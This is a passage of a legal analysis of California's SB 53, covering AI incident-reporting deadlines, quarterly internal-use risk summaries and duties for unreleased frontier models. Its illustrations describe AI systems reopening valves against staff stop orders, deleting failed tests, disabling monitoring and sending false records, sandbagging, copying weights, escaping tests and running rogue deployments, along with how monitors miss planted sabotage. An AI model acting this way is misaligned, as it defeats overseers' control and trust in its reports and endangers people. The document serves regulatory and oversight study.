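The description of the recipient ends with "and as required by law", which is ambiguous. The phrase could mean that the developer must choose an authority that another law requires it to notify, that it must follow any procedure other laws set for the notice, or that it must disclose only if another law already requires it to.

The third reading is the least plausible because it would leave paragraph (2) with almost no effect and conflicts with the instruction to construe the act liberally. The choice between the first two readings makes little practical difference, because section 5(c) of the bill preserves duties under other laws. For example, if a separate law requires an employer to tell a workplace safety agency about a badly injured employee, the employer must do so whatever SB 53 requires. The safe course is to notify the authority best placed to respond,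 as well as any authority that another law names.

### Whether the developer still owes the fifteen-day report

The fifteen-day reporting provision begins with "Subject to paragraph (2)". It is unclear whether the 24-hour disclosure replaces the report to Cal OES or is required in addition to it.

The case for replacement is that "subject to" usually gives priority to the other provision. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary can be read this way, because it gives the deadline as 15 days "unless" there is an imminent risk. The synopsis at the start of the committee's September analysis also gives the deadline as 15 days unless there is an imminent threat, "in which case" the developer must report to law enforcement within 24 hours.

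Later in the same document, however, the committee wrote that after alerting law enforcement, developers "would then still have 15 days to report the critical incident to OES". This passage is a better guide than the synopsis because it explains how the two duties fit together, while the synopsis compresses them into one sentence.

The statute's wording also fits this reading. A provision that is "subject to" another needs to give way only where the two conflict, and a developer can comply with both by calling the police today and filing with Cal OES next week. Paragraph (1) requires the developer to "report" and paragraph (2) requires it to "disclose", which suggests two separate acts. "Subject to" still has a purpose on this reading, because it makes clear that a developer can't use the 15 days as a reason to delay an emergency notice.

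It would also be odd for the 24-hour disclosure to replace the 15-day report. The act does not require the police to pass a disclosure on to Cal OES, so the agency could receive reports of incidents in which the danger had passed but not of those that put lives at immediate risk.

The developer most likely owes both. The second filing takes little effort, and a large developer that wrongly omits it risks a civil penalty. Under the statute, the 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, so the count does not restart after the call to the police, even though the committee's phrase "then still have 15 days" could suggest that it does.

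### Dangers that have not yet hurt anyone

Paragraph (2) applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds of incident require harm, so it does not create a general duty to warn.

Suppose a developer's monitoring shows that a user has obtained expert-level help with making a nerve agent and has written that he will release it tomorrow. Many people could die, but nobody has been hurt yet. The act does not require the developer to tell anyone, because there has been no weight breach, the model is under control and has not deceived its developer, and no harm has resulted from a catastrophic risk. The developer may still call the police, as any responsible company would.

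The committee's example of an event that developers would have to disclose under the 24-hour rule was "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon", but under the enacted definition, that discovery alone is not enough. Somebody would have to release the weapon or suffer harm in some other way, such as an accident while making it. On the narrow reading of "materialization", even a few deaths might not be enough.

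Deception is the main way a danger can qualify as a critical safety incident before it hurts anyone. As *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, the deception clause therefore often determines whether such an event is reportable at all. Suppose a model working on a hospital's computer network disables the developer's monitoring and sends back false activity records, and engineers then find that it is about to shut down the intensive care unit's equipment. If the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, the event is a critical safety incident even though no one has been injured, and the 24-hour duty applies. If the same model did the same thing openly and left accurate records, the duty would not apply until someone was hurt.

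The one narrow exception involves property damage, which can be a form of harm from a catastrophic risk. An autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion worth of equipment could count as such harm without injuring anyone. If the attack then threatened lives, the developer would have to disclose it within 24 hours.

Even a minor injury from loss of control makes the event a critical safety incident. The 24-hour duty then applies if the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to other people.

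### A case with both clocks

In this invented case, a food company uses an AI agent, built on a developer's frontier model, to run the refrigeration at its warehouses in Fresno and Stockton. The refrigerant is ammonia, which is toxic. The case assumes that a customer's loss of control over a model counts as loss of control under SB 53. All times are Pacific.

| Time | Event | Fifteen-day report | 24-hour disclosure |
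|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, December 10, 10:40 p.m. | In Fresno, the agent reopens a valve after staff have closed it twice and told the agent to stop. Leaking ammonia injures a worker's lungs. | The incident has happened, but the developer doesn't know about it. | Not started |
| Friday, December 11, 7:15 a.m. | A support worker at the developer reads an email from the food company. It describes the injury and mentions that the agent also runs the Stockton site. | Arguably starts | Arguably starts |
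| 1:00 p.m. | The incident team confirms from the logs that the agent ignored the commands to stop. | Has started on almost any reading | Still arguable |
| 4:20 p.m. | An engineer finds that the agent is overriding the same kind of valve in Stockton, where the night shift starts at 6:00. | Running | Has clearly started |
| 4:35 p.m. | The developer calls the Stockton fire department and the food company. | Running | Done |
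| 5:50 p.m. | Staff in Stockton cut the agent's access to the valves. | Running | Done |
| Monday, December 14 | The developer files a short report through the Cal OES portal. | Done | Done |
| Thursday, December 17 | The developer learns that the leak injured a second worker in Fresno. | It may file an amended report. | No new danger |
| Monday, December 28 | The fifteen-day period ends, after its extension from Saturday, December 26. | Last day to file | Not affected |

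The fire department is an appropriate recipient because it is a public safety agency with jurisdiction and can evacuate the building. On the reading that the developer must make both disclosures, the call does not replace the report to Cal OES. If the developer had not called anyone by 5:50 p.m., it would probably still have had to make the disclosure, because the duty arises when the developer discovers the danger and nothing in the act cancels it when the danger ends.

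It is unclear whose knowledge counts, but the fifteen-day deadline here is the same either way because the support worker and the incident team both learned of the injury on Friday. The deadline for the 24-hour disclosure could differ. If the developer discovered the danger when the support worker read the email, the period ends at 7:15 a.m. on Saturday. If only the engineer's finding counts as discovery, it ends at 4:20 p.m. that day. A call at noon would be late on the first view and on time on the second.

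## Preparing the quarterly summary of risk from internal use

Unlike the two incident duties, the quarterly summary is required even when nothing has gone wrong. Section 22757.12(d) requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. That sentence is nearly all the guidance a compliance team gets. The Cal OES reporting page calls the filings "periodic summaries" but doesn't explain what they should contain or when the first one is due.

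According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and instead had developers send confidential summaries to the state.

### What the wording requires

The developer has to provide only "a summary", so it can keep the full assessment to itself. The act is more specific about the transparency report that a large developer publishes with a new model, which must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps the developer took under its framework. That list is a sensible minimum for the quarterly summary too. A developer could argue that the Legislature deliberately left results out of the quarterly duty, since it required them in the transparency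 report, but it is hard to summarize an assessment without giving its result.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't confined to published documents, so it also limits what a developer can leave out of the summary. Suppose assessors conclude that a model is unlikely to sabotage the company's research, but add that their tests would have missed a model that recognized them as tests. A summary that gives only the conclusion could be misleading.

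"Any assessment" most likely means every assessment, including one that finds the risk to be low. Section 22757.13(b) requires Cal OES to set up a channel for summaries of assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", and a company can assess that potential and find that it is tiny. A developer might object that the act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, so an assessment that finds no material risk isn't an assessment of catastrophic risk. Under that reading, the state would receive summaries only for models that the company itself considered dangerous.

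It is less clear how formal an assessment has to be. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a group that evaluates AI models, draws partly on SB 53. It has a developer run quick, possibly automated tests at many points, such as after each stage of later training, before new teams get access to the model, and before the model runs significant internal operations. A company that followed it might run dozens of tests in a quarter. A test score becomes part of an assessment of catastrophic risk only when somebody uses it to judge how likely a catastrophe is or how bad it could be, and the company should summarize that judgment.

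The risk must be one "resulting from internal use", a phrase the act doesn't define. The duty doesn't cover assessments of what customers might do with a model after its release, but many assessments cover both customer and internal use. If tests show that a model can give expert-level help with a nerve agent, the result is relevant to misuse by customers and also by employees, who may have access to a version without safety filters. The developer should summarize at least the part about employees. The duty covers only the developer's own frontier models, so a company whose engineers use a rival's model doesn't have to report on that use.

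#### The schedule

By default, a company must submit a summary "every three months", but the act sets no date for the first one. The cautious approach is to count from January 1, 2026, when the act took effect. A company that was already large would then have had summaries due on April 1, July 1 and October 1. Its fourth would be due on January 1, 2027, a holiday, so under the day-counting rules described earlier it would probably have until Monday, January 4. A company could also argue that the three months start with its first assessment, since it had nothing to summarize before then. This would delay its deadlines by a few weeks at most if it assessed its models early in the year. But there is good reason to doubt the argument, because a company could gain considerably more time by putting off the assessment.

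The developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by specifying it in writing to Cal OES. The act does not require the agency's approval. If the state thought the schedule unreasonable, the act's remedy would be a lawsuit by the Attorney General. The default three-month schedule presumably applies until the developer sends this notice, so the developer should send it before the first three-month date passes.

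The act doesn't define "reasonable" either. A yearly schedule would be hard to defend because a company can start using a model and replace it with a stronger one within months. A schedule tied to events is easier to justify. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) recommends an update within 14 days of any change that undermines the developer's case that internal use is safe, plus a quarterly report in case many small changes add up. A developer could more easily defend promising updates within 14 days of such changes and a full summary every six months than promising only the six-month summary. A schedule based only on events would also need a maximum interval between filings, since the developer could otherwise go a year without filing.

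The "written updates, as appropriate" at the end of the sentence are probably updates to the schedule, because the phrase directly follows the requirement to communicate the schedule in writing. They could also be updates to the summaries, for instance when a new finding reverses the last summary's conclusion. A developer that sends both kinds of update doesn't need to decide which reading is right.

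### Whether the developer must assess anything

Read on its own, subdivision (d) requires a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that made none has nothing to summarize. Delaney and colleagues write that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to produce reports on internal-use risk that cover their safeguards and remaining risks. That is closer to good practice than to what the text requires, and they acknowledge that their recommendations go beyond the legal minimum.

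The act's requirements for the frontier AI framework fill part of the gap. Section 22757.12(a)(10) requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "assessing and managing catastrophic risk" from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Subsection (a)(4) requires it to describe how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". The developer must comply with its framework.

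How much this achieves depends on the wording of the developer's framework. If the developer promises an assessment before any model gets write access to its training code, skipping the assessment violates the act, which is a bigger problem than the missing summary. It would be hard to prove that a developer broke its promise in any given quarter if it promised assessments "where appropriate".

A framework stating that the company doesn't assess internal use at all would be harder to reconcile with the statute, which is written as though the developer has some approach to assessing the risk. But the committee's analysis described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, and "whether" suggests that a company could answer no. The best reading is probably that the act requires a developer to have a process for assessing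 internal use and to follow it, but lets the developer decide how often and how thoroughly to do so.

The act doesn't expressly require a company to file in a quarter when it completed no assessment. But if the company files nothing, Cal OES can't tell whether it had nothing to report or forgot to file. The company can remove this doubt with a two-sentence filing stating that it completed no new assessment that quarter and still relies on the one it summarized on a given date. If it no longer relies on that assessment, it needs a new one.

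### Steps for a compliance team

The act prescribes no procedure, so the following one combines the statute's wording with recommendations from Delaney and colleagues.

1. **List the models in internal use.** The list should include unreleased models, released models that staff use with extra tools or permissions, and "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests. It should also record what each model can reach, such as source code, training systems or model weights.
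2. **Gather the assessments.** The safety team will have some of them. The security team may have assessed whether an employee could steal or misuse a model, and an outside evaluator may have written a report. Each assessment needs a date so that the team can tell which ones are new since the last filing.
3. **Summarize each one.** The summary should cover the method, the result, the mitigations (the safeguards that reduce the risk) and the uncertainty.
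4. **File through the Cal OES portal.** The team should save proof of the date.
5. **Keep the basis.** The act's five-year retention rule doesn't apply to these filings. The full assessment, the test results and the name of whoever approved the summary would still help the company show that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Delaney and colleagues would let a developer report only on its highest-risk model if it explains why the argument also applies to similar models. This is a reasonable way to choose which models to assess, since companies create many short-lived variants, but it is less safe for deciding what to summarize, because the words "any assessment" also cover a second model's assessment if the company did one.

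For the third step, they suggest assessing means, motive and opportunity: whether the model could cause the harm and hide it, whether it is inclined to, and whether its permissions and the company's monitoring would give it the chance. They ask the same questions about employees who might misuse a model. Evidence on motive includes "honeypot" tests, which give a model what looks like an unwatched chance to act against its developer. Evidence on opportunity includes how often the monitoring catches misbehavior that staff have planted.

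The table shows what a useful summary might contain for an invented model that writes and reviews code for a company's AI research.

| Item | Invented summary |
|---|---|
| Model and use | An unreleased model. About 400 engineers use it, and it can change training code. |
| Method | 120 honeypot tasks, and 50 acts of sabotage that staff planted to test the monitoring. |
| Result | The model misbehaved in 3 of the 120 tasks, each time by deleting a test it had failed. It never tried to copy its weights. The company judges the catastrophic risk to be low. |
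| Mitigation | An automated monitor checks every action, and a person approves each change to training code. |
| Uncertainty | The monitor missed 4 of the 50 planted acts. In 30 tasks, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, so the results may look better than its ordinary behavior. |
| What would change the conclusion | Giving the model write access to the monitoring system, or letting it change training code without approval. |

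The company could have written only "We tested the model for sabotage and judge the catastrophic risk to be low." That might satisfy the wording of subdivision (d), but it would give an official little to ask about. An official who read the longer version could ask what the four missed acts had in common.

A company shortening its summary is most likely to cut the discussion of uncertainty. Delaney and colleagues want reports to include the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and to explain why any expected evidence is missing. They also describe at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally let the content of models' written reasoning influence their training, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic was uncertain how much the incident involving Claude Mythos Preview had affected the final model's reasoning. A summary that relies on reading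 a model's reasoning to detect bad intentions should mention such an incident.

They also recommend putting information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex, because details of access controls could help a malicious employee. SB 53 already makes the whole summary confidential, so the annex matters mainly if the company publishes the rest or circulates it among staff.

### What developers say about their filings

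Cal OES doesn't publish the summaries, and companies have said little about them. Anthropic's announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework says the framework covers the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control, both of which can arise from internal use, but the announcement doesn't mention the quarterly filings. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it listed confidential summaries of risk from "internally-deployed models" among the bill's requirements and said the requirements would formalize practices it and many other companies already followed.

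OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't mention the summaries or a schedule for them. Under the framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the model reports for its most capable models, but those reports are separate from the summaries. The framework's risk assessment process covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, but it covers models used inside the company only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

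Section 22757.12(a)(10) is broader. It covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general, with circumvention of oversight as one example. An employee who used an unreleased model to plan a biological attack would create a risk from internal use even if the model followed every instruction. OpenAI's framework describes screening and monitoring of staff among its security measures, and the company may assess this kind of misuse under its separate Preparedness Framework. If it does, it must still send Cal OES a summary of that assessment, because subdivision (d) isn't limited to assessments the company commits to in its compliance document.

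Google DeepMind's safety framework, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, describes safeguards for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes the company's processes for developing and deploying frontier AI. Neither description concerns a filing with the state. No large developer, including these four and xAI, appears to have announced a schedule other than the three-month default. One of them could have privately notified Cal OES of a different schedule, since the act requires a letter to the agency but no public notice.

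Anthropic's voluntary risk reports show why a company might want a schedule other than quarterly. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, a news article about the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, describes the company's plan to publish risk reports every three to six months. If Anthropic leaves five months between two reports, at least one quarterly summary will fall due before the second report is ready. Anthropic could then summarize smaller assessments, reaffirm the last report, or tell Cal OES that its filings will follow the public reports.

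### What public risk reports can contain

Anthropic's public risk reports show what an assessment of internal use can contain, although they aren't its filings under SB 53. Delaney and colleagues based many of their recommendations on the kinds of assessment in these reports. They list dangers such as a model secretly copying its own weights out of the company or sabotaging the training of its successors, citing Anthropic's February 2026 report and a related report on one model.

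Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which Delaney and colleagues also cite, gives more examples. Before using the model internally, Anthropic conducted a 24-hour review that included checking whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. In a separate trial, Anthropic gave some people a helpful-only version to assist with a virology protocol and compared them with people who had either the older Claude Opus 4.6 or no model. Such a trial is relevant to internal use because employees may have access to the helpful-only version.

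Outsiders can review such reports too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites METR's reviews of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage and of the February 2026 report's section on automated research.

A company might tell Cal OES only that it assessed the risk of a model sabotaging its research and found the risk to be low. Even if that were true, the official reading the summary wouldn't learn why the risk was low. One possible reason is that the model is too weak to do much harm. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, it explicitly stated that the model's limited ability to work as an agent made certain sabotage tests unnecessary. Delaney and colleagues consider this the kind of safety argument most likely to weaken, because models keep improving. A company that relies on it should say which new capability would invalidate it,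 and the official should look for that capability in the next summary.

The quality of the tests also affects how an official should read a series of summaries. If four summaries in a row report low risk, the risk may have stayed low, or it may have risen without the tests detecting it. The series is much better evidence if the company also reports how often its tests catch problems that staff have planted.

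Delaney and colleagues would let companies redact their public reports to protect intellectual property or public safety, but want regulators to receive reports as complete as reasonably possible. Under SB 53, however, a state official with a short summary might see less than a member of the public who reads the full public report. For Anthropic, the official can at least read the public report alongside the summary. If a company publishes no assessment of its internal use, the summary may be all the official has.

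Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that regulators have to take these summaries at face value, because the act requires neither the underlying data nor an independent check. They also call quarterly reports on constantly changing systems "periodic snapshots of moving targets". The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* is more optimistic about the law as a whole and says its approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. Kwon and Casper's view is more convincing for the quarterly summary, because the act gives Cal OES no express power to demand the full assessment or to test a model.

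The official can still ask for more information, and a developer can volunteer it. The most useful addition would be an outside review, with the reviewer's disagreements left in.

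## Which duties reach a model that has not been released

A company may have a new model for weeks or months before any customer can use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first. They think companies may keep some of these systems in-house permanently, because a system that speeds up AI research gives its owner a lead over competitors. If all of a law's duties began at release, the law would never apply to a model kept in-house permanently.

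Most of SB 53's duties can begin before a model is deployed, which under the act means making it available to a third party. Only the transparency report isn't required until deployment. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws in the United States and Europe and found that "deploy" could usually be read more broadly than public release. California's definition doesn't allow that reading, so the act covers in-house models through other wording.

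### The duties at each stage

The table shows the duties of a large frontier developer, which owes all of them. The framework and quarterly summary duties don't apply to a smaller frontier developer. Quotations are from the California Legislature's enacted text.

| Duty | In training | In internal use | Shared with outside testers | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Yes, mainly for security: it must cover "unreleased model weights" | Yes: it must cover risk from "internal use" | Yes: it must cover "using third parties to assess" risk | Yes: it must cover "the decision to deploy" |
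| Transparency report | No: the trigger is "deploying" | No: no "third party" has the model | No, if access is mainly for "developing or evaluating" it | Yes: "before, or concurrently with, deploying" |
| Fifteen-day report | Yes, once the model is one of the company's "frontier models" | Yes: the form asks about "internal use" | Yes, except for deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior" | Yes: "any critical safety incident" |
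| 24-hour disclosure | Yes, on the same condition | Yes: the trigger is "imminent risk", not release | Yes, with the same exception | Yes: "imminent risk" |
| Quarterly summary | Probably not: the act lists "development" and "use" separately | Yes: "internal use of its frontier models" | Only for the developer's own use: "internal" | Only for the developer's own use: "internal" |
| Ban on false statements | Yes, once it is a frontier model: catastrophic risk includes risk from "development" | Yes: it includes risk from "use" | Yes: "a materially false or misleading statement" can be a private one | Yes: it includes risk from "deployment" |
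| Whistleblower protection | Yes, even below the compute threshold: "foundation model" | Yes: risk from "use" | Yes for the developer's staff, probably not for the testers: "covered employee" | Yes: risk from "deployment" |

A company with enough revenue must have a framework from the first day of its first frontier training run, before it has a finished model. But the act requires it to review risk assessments only when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". A developer could train a model for three months without reviewing any assessments and still comply, unless it committed to more in its own framework.

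The ban on false statements doesn't require a company to disclose anything, so staying silent about a dangerous model in training doesn't violate it. A company probably would violate the ban if it told its outside testers that the model had failed a test of weapons capability when the model had passed.

Whistleblower protection has the widest reach. An employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents can report to the Attorney General as soon as they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Reporting is voluntary, and the employee doesn't have to wait for an incident, a release or the end of a quarter.

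SB 53's whistleblower protections probably don't cover outside testers. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Legislature, late changes to the bill removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. A tester who finds something alarming in an unreleased model may therefore be able to disclose it only if their contract with the developer allows it.

### Testers, partners and sister companies

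The exception for testers depends on the "primary purpose" of their access. Suppose a bank receives an unreleased model for three months, uses it to check its own software for flaws, and sends the developer a page of comments at the end. The bank's main purpose is to use the model, even if the developer calls it a tester. Giving the bank access is therefore deployment, and the transparency report is due by the time the bank gets that access.

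The act sets no minimum number of recipients for a model to count as deployed. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and did not make it generally available. A footnote in the model's system card, a long document on its abilities and risks, describes it as unreleased. Under SB 53 it was almost certainly deployed, because the partners were third parties and received the model to use it. The act lets a company put its transparency report inside a system card, so publishing the card at that point was also the natural way to comply. Anthropic had earlier given outside groups, including government organizations, access to the model to evaluate its dangers, which did not count as deployment.

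The act is less clear about a developer that lets a sister company, such as one that runs a social network, use an unreleased model. It counts an affiliate's revenue toward the $500 million threshold but doesn't specify whether an affiliate is a "third party". If it is, giving it access to the model is deployment and requires a transparency report. Otherwise, the sister company's use is arguably internal, and any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use belongs in the quarterly summary. A large developer can't sensibly argue that the arrangement is neither deployment nor internal use.

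### Before a training run passes the compute threshold

A frontier developer may not yet have a frontier model early in its first big training run, because the definition covers only a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations over 90 days at a steady rate. The run passes the threshold at the end of day 30. On day 20, when the total is about 6.7 × 10^25, a thief copies the unfinished model's weights. The next day the thief uses them to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

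If the model had passed the threshold, this would be a weight breach resulting in death, and the developer would have to report it within fifteen days. But on day 20, training had used only two-thirds of the computing power needed to reach the threshold, so the act, read literally, doesn't require a report.

The opposing argument starts with the definition of a frontier developer as someone who has trained "or initiated the training of, a frontier model". That phrase seems to treat a model as a frontier model from the start of its training run. The instruction to construe the act liberally supports this reading. The alternative reading also has an odd result, since a theft could become reportable just because it happened ten days later.

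The literal reading still seems better, because a developer can start training a frontier model and not yet have one on day 20. Incidents like this one also fit among the foundation-model incidents that the act only encourages developers to report, though a sensible company would report them anyway.

On day 40, the model has used 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the amount of computing power set in the definition, so it is already a frontier model. A lawyer could push the literal reading further and argue that a model "was trained" only when its training is over. But companies often keep training a model until shortly before release, and sometimes afterward, so this argument would remove most unreleased models from an act that expressly covers "unreleased model weights" and internal use.

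The act is harder to apply to incidents that straddle day 30. If the thief steals the weights on day 20 but the patient dies on day 40, the developer's model has passed the threshold and the stolen copy never will, at least in the developer's hands. The act gives no rule for deciding whether the two are the same model. Deception that continues past day 30 is easier to classify. If the model is still sending false records to its monitors on day 31, it is now doing so as a frontier model, and the developer must report the behavior if it meets the rest of the deception test.

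A run at a steady rate crosses 10^26 operations after a fraction of its length equal to 10^26 divided by its planned total. A 90-day run of 10^27 operations crosses on day 9, and a 90-day run of 1.2 × 10^26 crosses on day 75, so the gap shrinks as training runs grow.

It matters most for a model that crosses the compute threshold late in training. In the example from the first section, a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model becomes a frontier model two-thirds of the way through the reinforcement learning, when it may already have been running code and using other tools for weeks.

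### What counts as internal use

It is still an open question whether the European Union's AI Act applies to models that a company uses only in-house, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). SB 53 avoids that question by naming internal use, and Kwon and Casper rank it, with New York's RAISE Act, as the most explicit of the laws and bills they compared. But the act doesn't define the phrase, and researchers define the nearest equivalent in different ways:

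- Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same definition and exclude tools that are built but not yet in operation.
- *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same models.
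- Delaney and colleagues include unreleased models, and released ones that staff use with more capability, more access or fewer safety filters than customers get.

SB 53's wording, "internal use of its frontier models", is broader than any of these definitions. It covers engineers who use the ordinary public version of a model to write training code, which the "exclusively" definition leaves out. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* mentions that one of the company's internal models produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is plainly internal use, but it hardly fits the "privileged tasks" definition, because proving a theorem does nothing to the company's training systems.

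#### Automated research

AI research done by models is the clearest case, and a large one. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labor. All three definitions cover an unreleased model that does such work, and so does the statute if the agents run on a frontier model.

Use at that scale is also "extensive" on any sensible view. Kwon and Casper point out that the act doesn't explain whether "extensively" refers to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, or how far they rely on its output. But the word appears only in the framework requirements. The quarterly summary covers internal use of any size, so a developer can't omit an assessment because only 20 people had access.

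#### Training runs

Training a model probably does not count as "use" under the act. The act defines catastrophic risk as coming from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and the list would be repetitive if "use" already included development.

The act requires the framework to cover risk "resulting from the internal use" of a model, and that wording does not extend to training. The best objection is that some training is as dangerous as use. In reinforcement learning, a model may run code and take thousands of actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the company's biggest reinforcement learning runs and internal deployments as the workloads it had considered riskiest. Both can give an advanced model access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The framework must also cover a model "circumventing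 oversight mechanisms", which could happen during training, but the act gives this as an example of risk from internal use. These dangers are still good reasons for a company to assess its training runs.

A training run may still involve another model that is certainly in use. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on data generated by other models. OpenAI's researchers have used the company's coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. If the older model planted a flaw in the newer one, the danger would result from internal use of the older model. A large developer that assesses this risk should summarize the assessment for the state, even though the newer model is still in training.

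#### Safety tests

The definition of "deploy" has an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but "internal use" has no such exception. The Legislature may have seen evaluation as different from use and thought a second exception unnecessary. It is at least as plausible that "internal use" includes evaluation, because lawmakers knew how to exclude evaluation and did so only for access by outsiders.

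The practical risk varies with the test. A model answering chemistry questions in a sealed environment can do very little, while a model trying to break into computers may find a way out of the test, as OpenAI's models did before attacking the company Hugging Face. A cautious developer would treat a test as internal use whenever the model can run code or reach real systems. If that turns out to be wrong, the only consequence is a longer summary.

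#### The date when internal use begins

Kwon and Casper describe in-house systems that move gradually from experiments into everyday work, with no clear moment of deployment. A developer can decide in advance which event will count as deployment and record the date it happens. A reasonable choice would be the first day on which people outside the training and testing teams can give the model real work.

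### Crossing a capability threshold

A large developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk", but the act does not require the developer to tell the state when a model crosses one.

Suppose tests show that an unreleased model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The transparency report isn't due, because no third party has the model. The incident duties don't apply, because the model hasn't harmed or deceived anyone. The quarterly summary is due on its usual date, and it has to cover the finding only if the finding is part of an assessment of risk from internal use. The developer has to take whatever steps it promised in its framework for a model at that level, which might include telling a government, but the act lets the developer decide what to promise.

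OpenAI's Astra model came close to this example in August 2026, though the concern was hacking rather than biology. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with critical cyber capabilities can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI said it was sharing the news because it thought transparency was important. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

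OpenAI made both disclosures voluntarily. It also paused Astra workloads that didn't meet its stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded by September 1 that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It also noted that the danger of unauthorized actions by the model applied to internal development as well as to release. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell California about either conclusion at the time.

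Developers have voluntarily given outsiders information about in-house models in other ways. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an evaluation group, access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how they used them. METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developers' knowledge. If a developer's own staff reached that conclusion about a frontier model, the developer would have until its next quarterly summary to report it under the act.

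### How late the state can learn of a dangerous capability

Suppose a developer files its summaries on the last day of each calendar quarter, which is one day before the default deadlines if the three months run from January 1. It begins using a new model internally on April 2. The model can carry out a devastating cyberattack on its own, but it causes no incident and the developer doesn't release it.

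| Assessment finished | Summary filed | Days after internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| April 10 | June 30 | 89 |
| July 5 | September 30 | 181 |
| Never | No summary required | No limit |

In the first row, the company assesses the model within eight days, but the state still waits almost three months for the summary. The summary may also be out of date, because it describes the model as it was on April 10, 81 days earlier, and engineers may have trained the model further or given it new tools since then.

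In the second row, the assessment comes five days too late for the June filing, which adds 92 days to the state's wait. The delay breaks the law only if the developer promised an earlier assessment in its framework, and Cal OES might not find out until the September summary, and possibly not even then.

In general, the delay equals the time the company takes to finish an assessment plus the wait for the next filing. The act limits only the wait, to about three months by default or longer under another reasonable schedule. A report on a much more capable model would arrive around mid-April under the 14-day updates that Delaney and colleagues recommend.

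These figures also count from the start of internal use. If the capability emerged during training, they exclude the weeks between its appearance and April 2.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on February 24, 2026, and announced the model publicly 42 days later, on April 7. During that time, Anthropic found that the model could on its own discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

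Anthropic intended its 24-hour review before internal use to provide assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's own infrastructure. If that review was an assessment of catastrophic risk, a summary was due on April 1 under the default schedule counted from January 1. That was day 36, so the state would have learned of the review six days before the public learned of the model. The summary might not have mentioned the model's hacking ability, because the review took place before internal use began.

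Whether the summary or the announcement came first depended on when internal use began. If it had begun on April 2 and the gap had again been 42 days, the state would have learned about the model from news of the announcement on May 14, 47 days before the June 30 summary.

#### GPT-6 Astra

The same calculation isn't possible for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a version had to pass before internal use, and a period of restricted access before more staff could use the model as a coding agent, but its account of internal deployment gives no date for either. OpenAI announced its concern about the model's hacking ability on August 7 and released the model 27 days later, on September 3.

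If OpenAI had made no announcement in August, its first required disclosure would probably have been the transparency report on September 3. A quarterly summary on the default schedule was due on October 1, 55 days after the August announcement. If OpenAI had decided not to release the model, only the October deadline would have applied, even though the model would have been just as capable.

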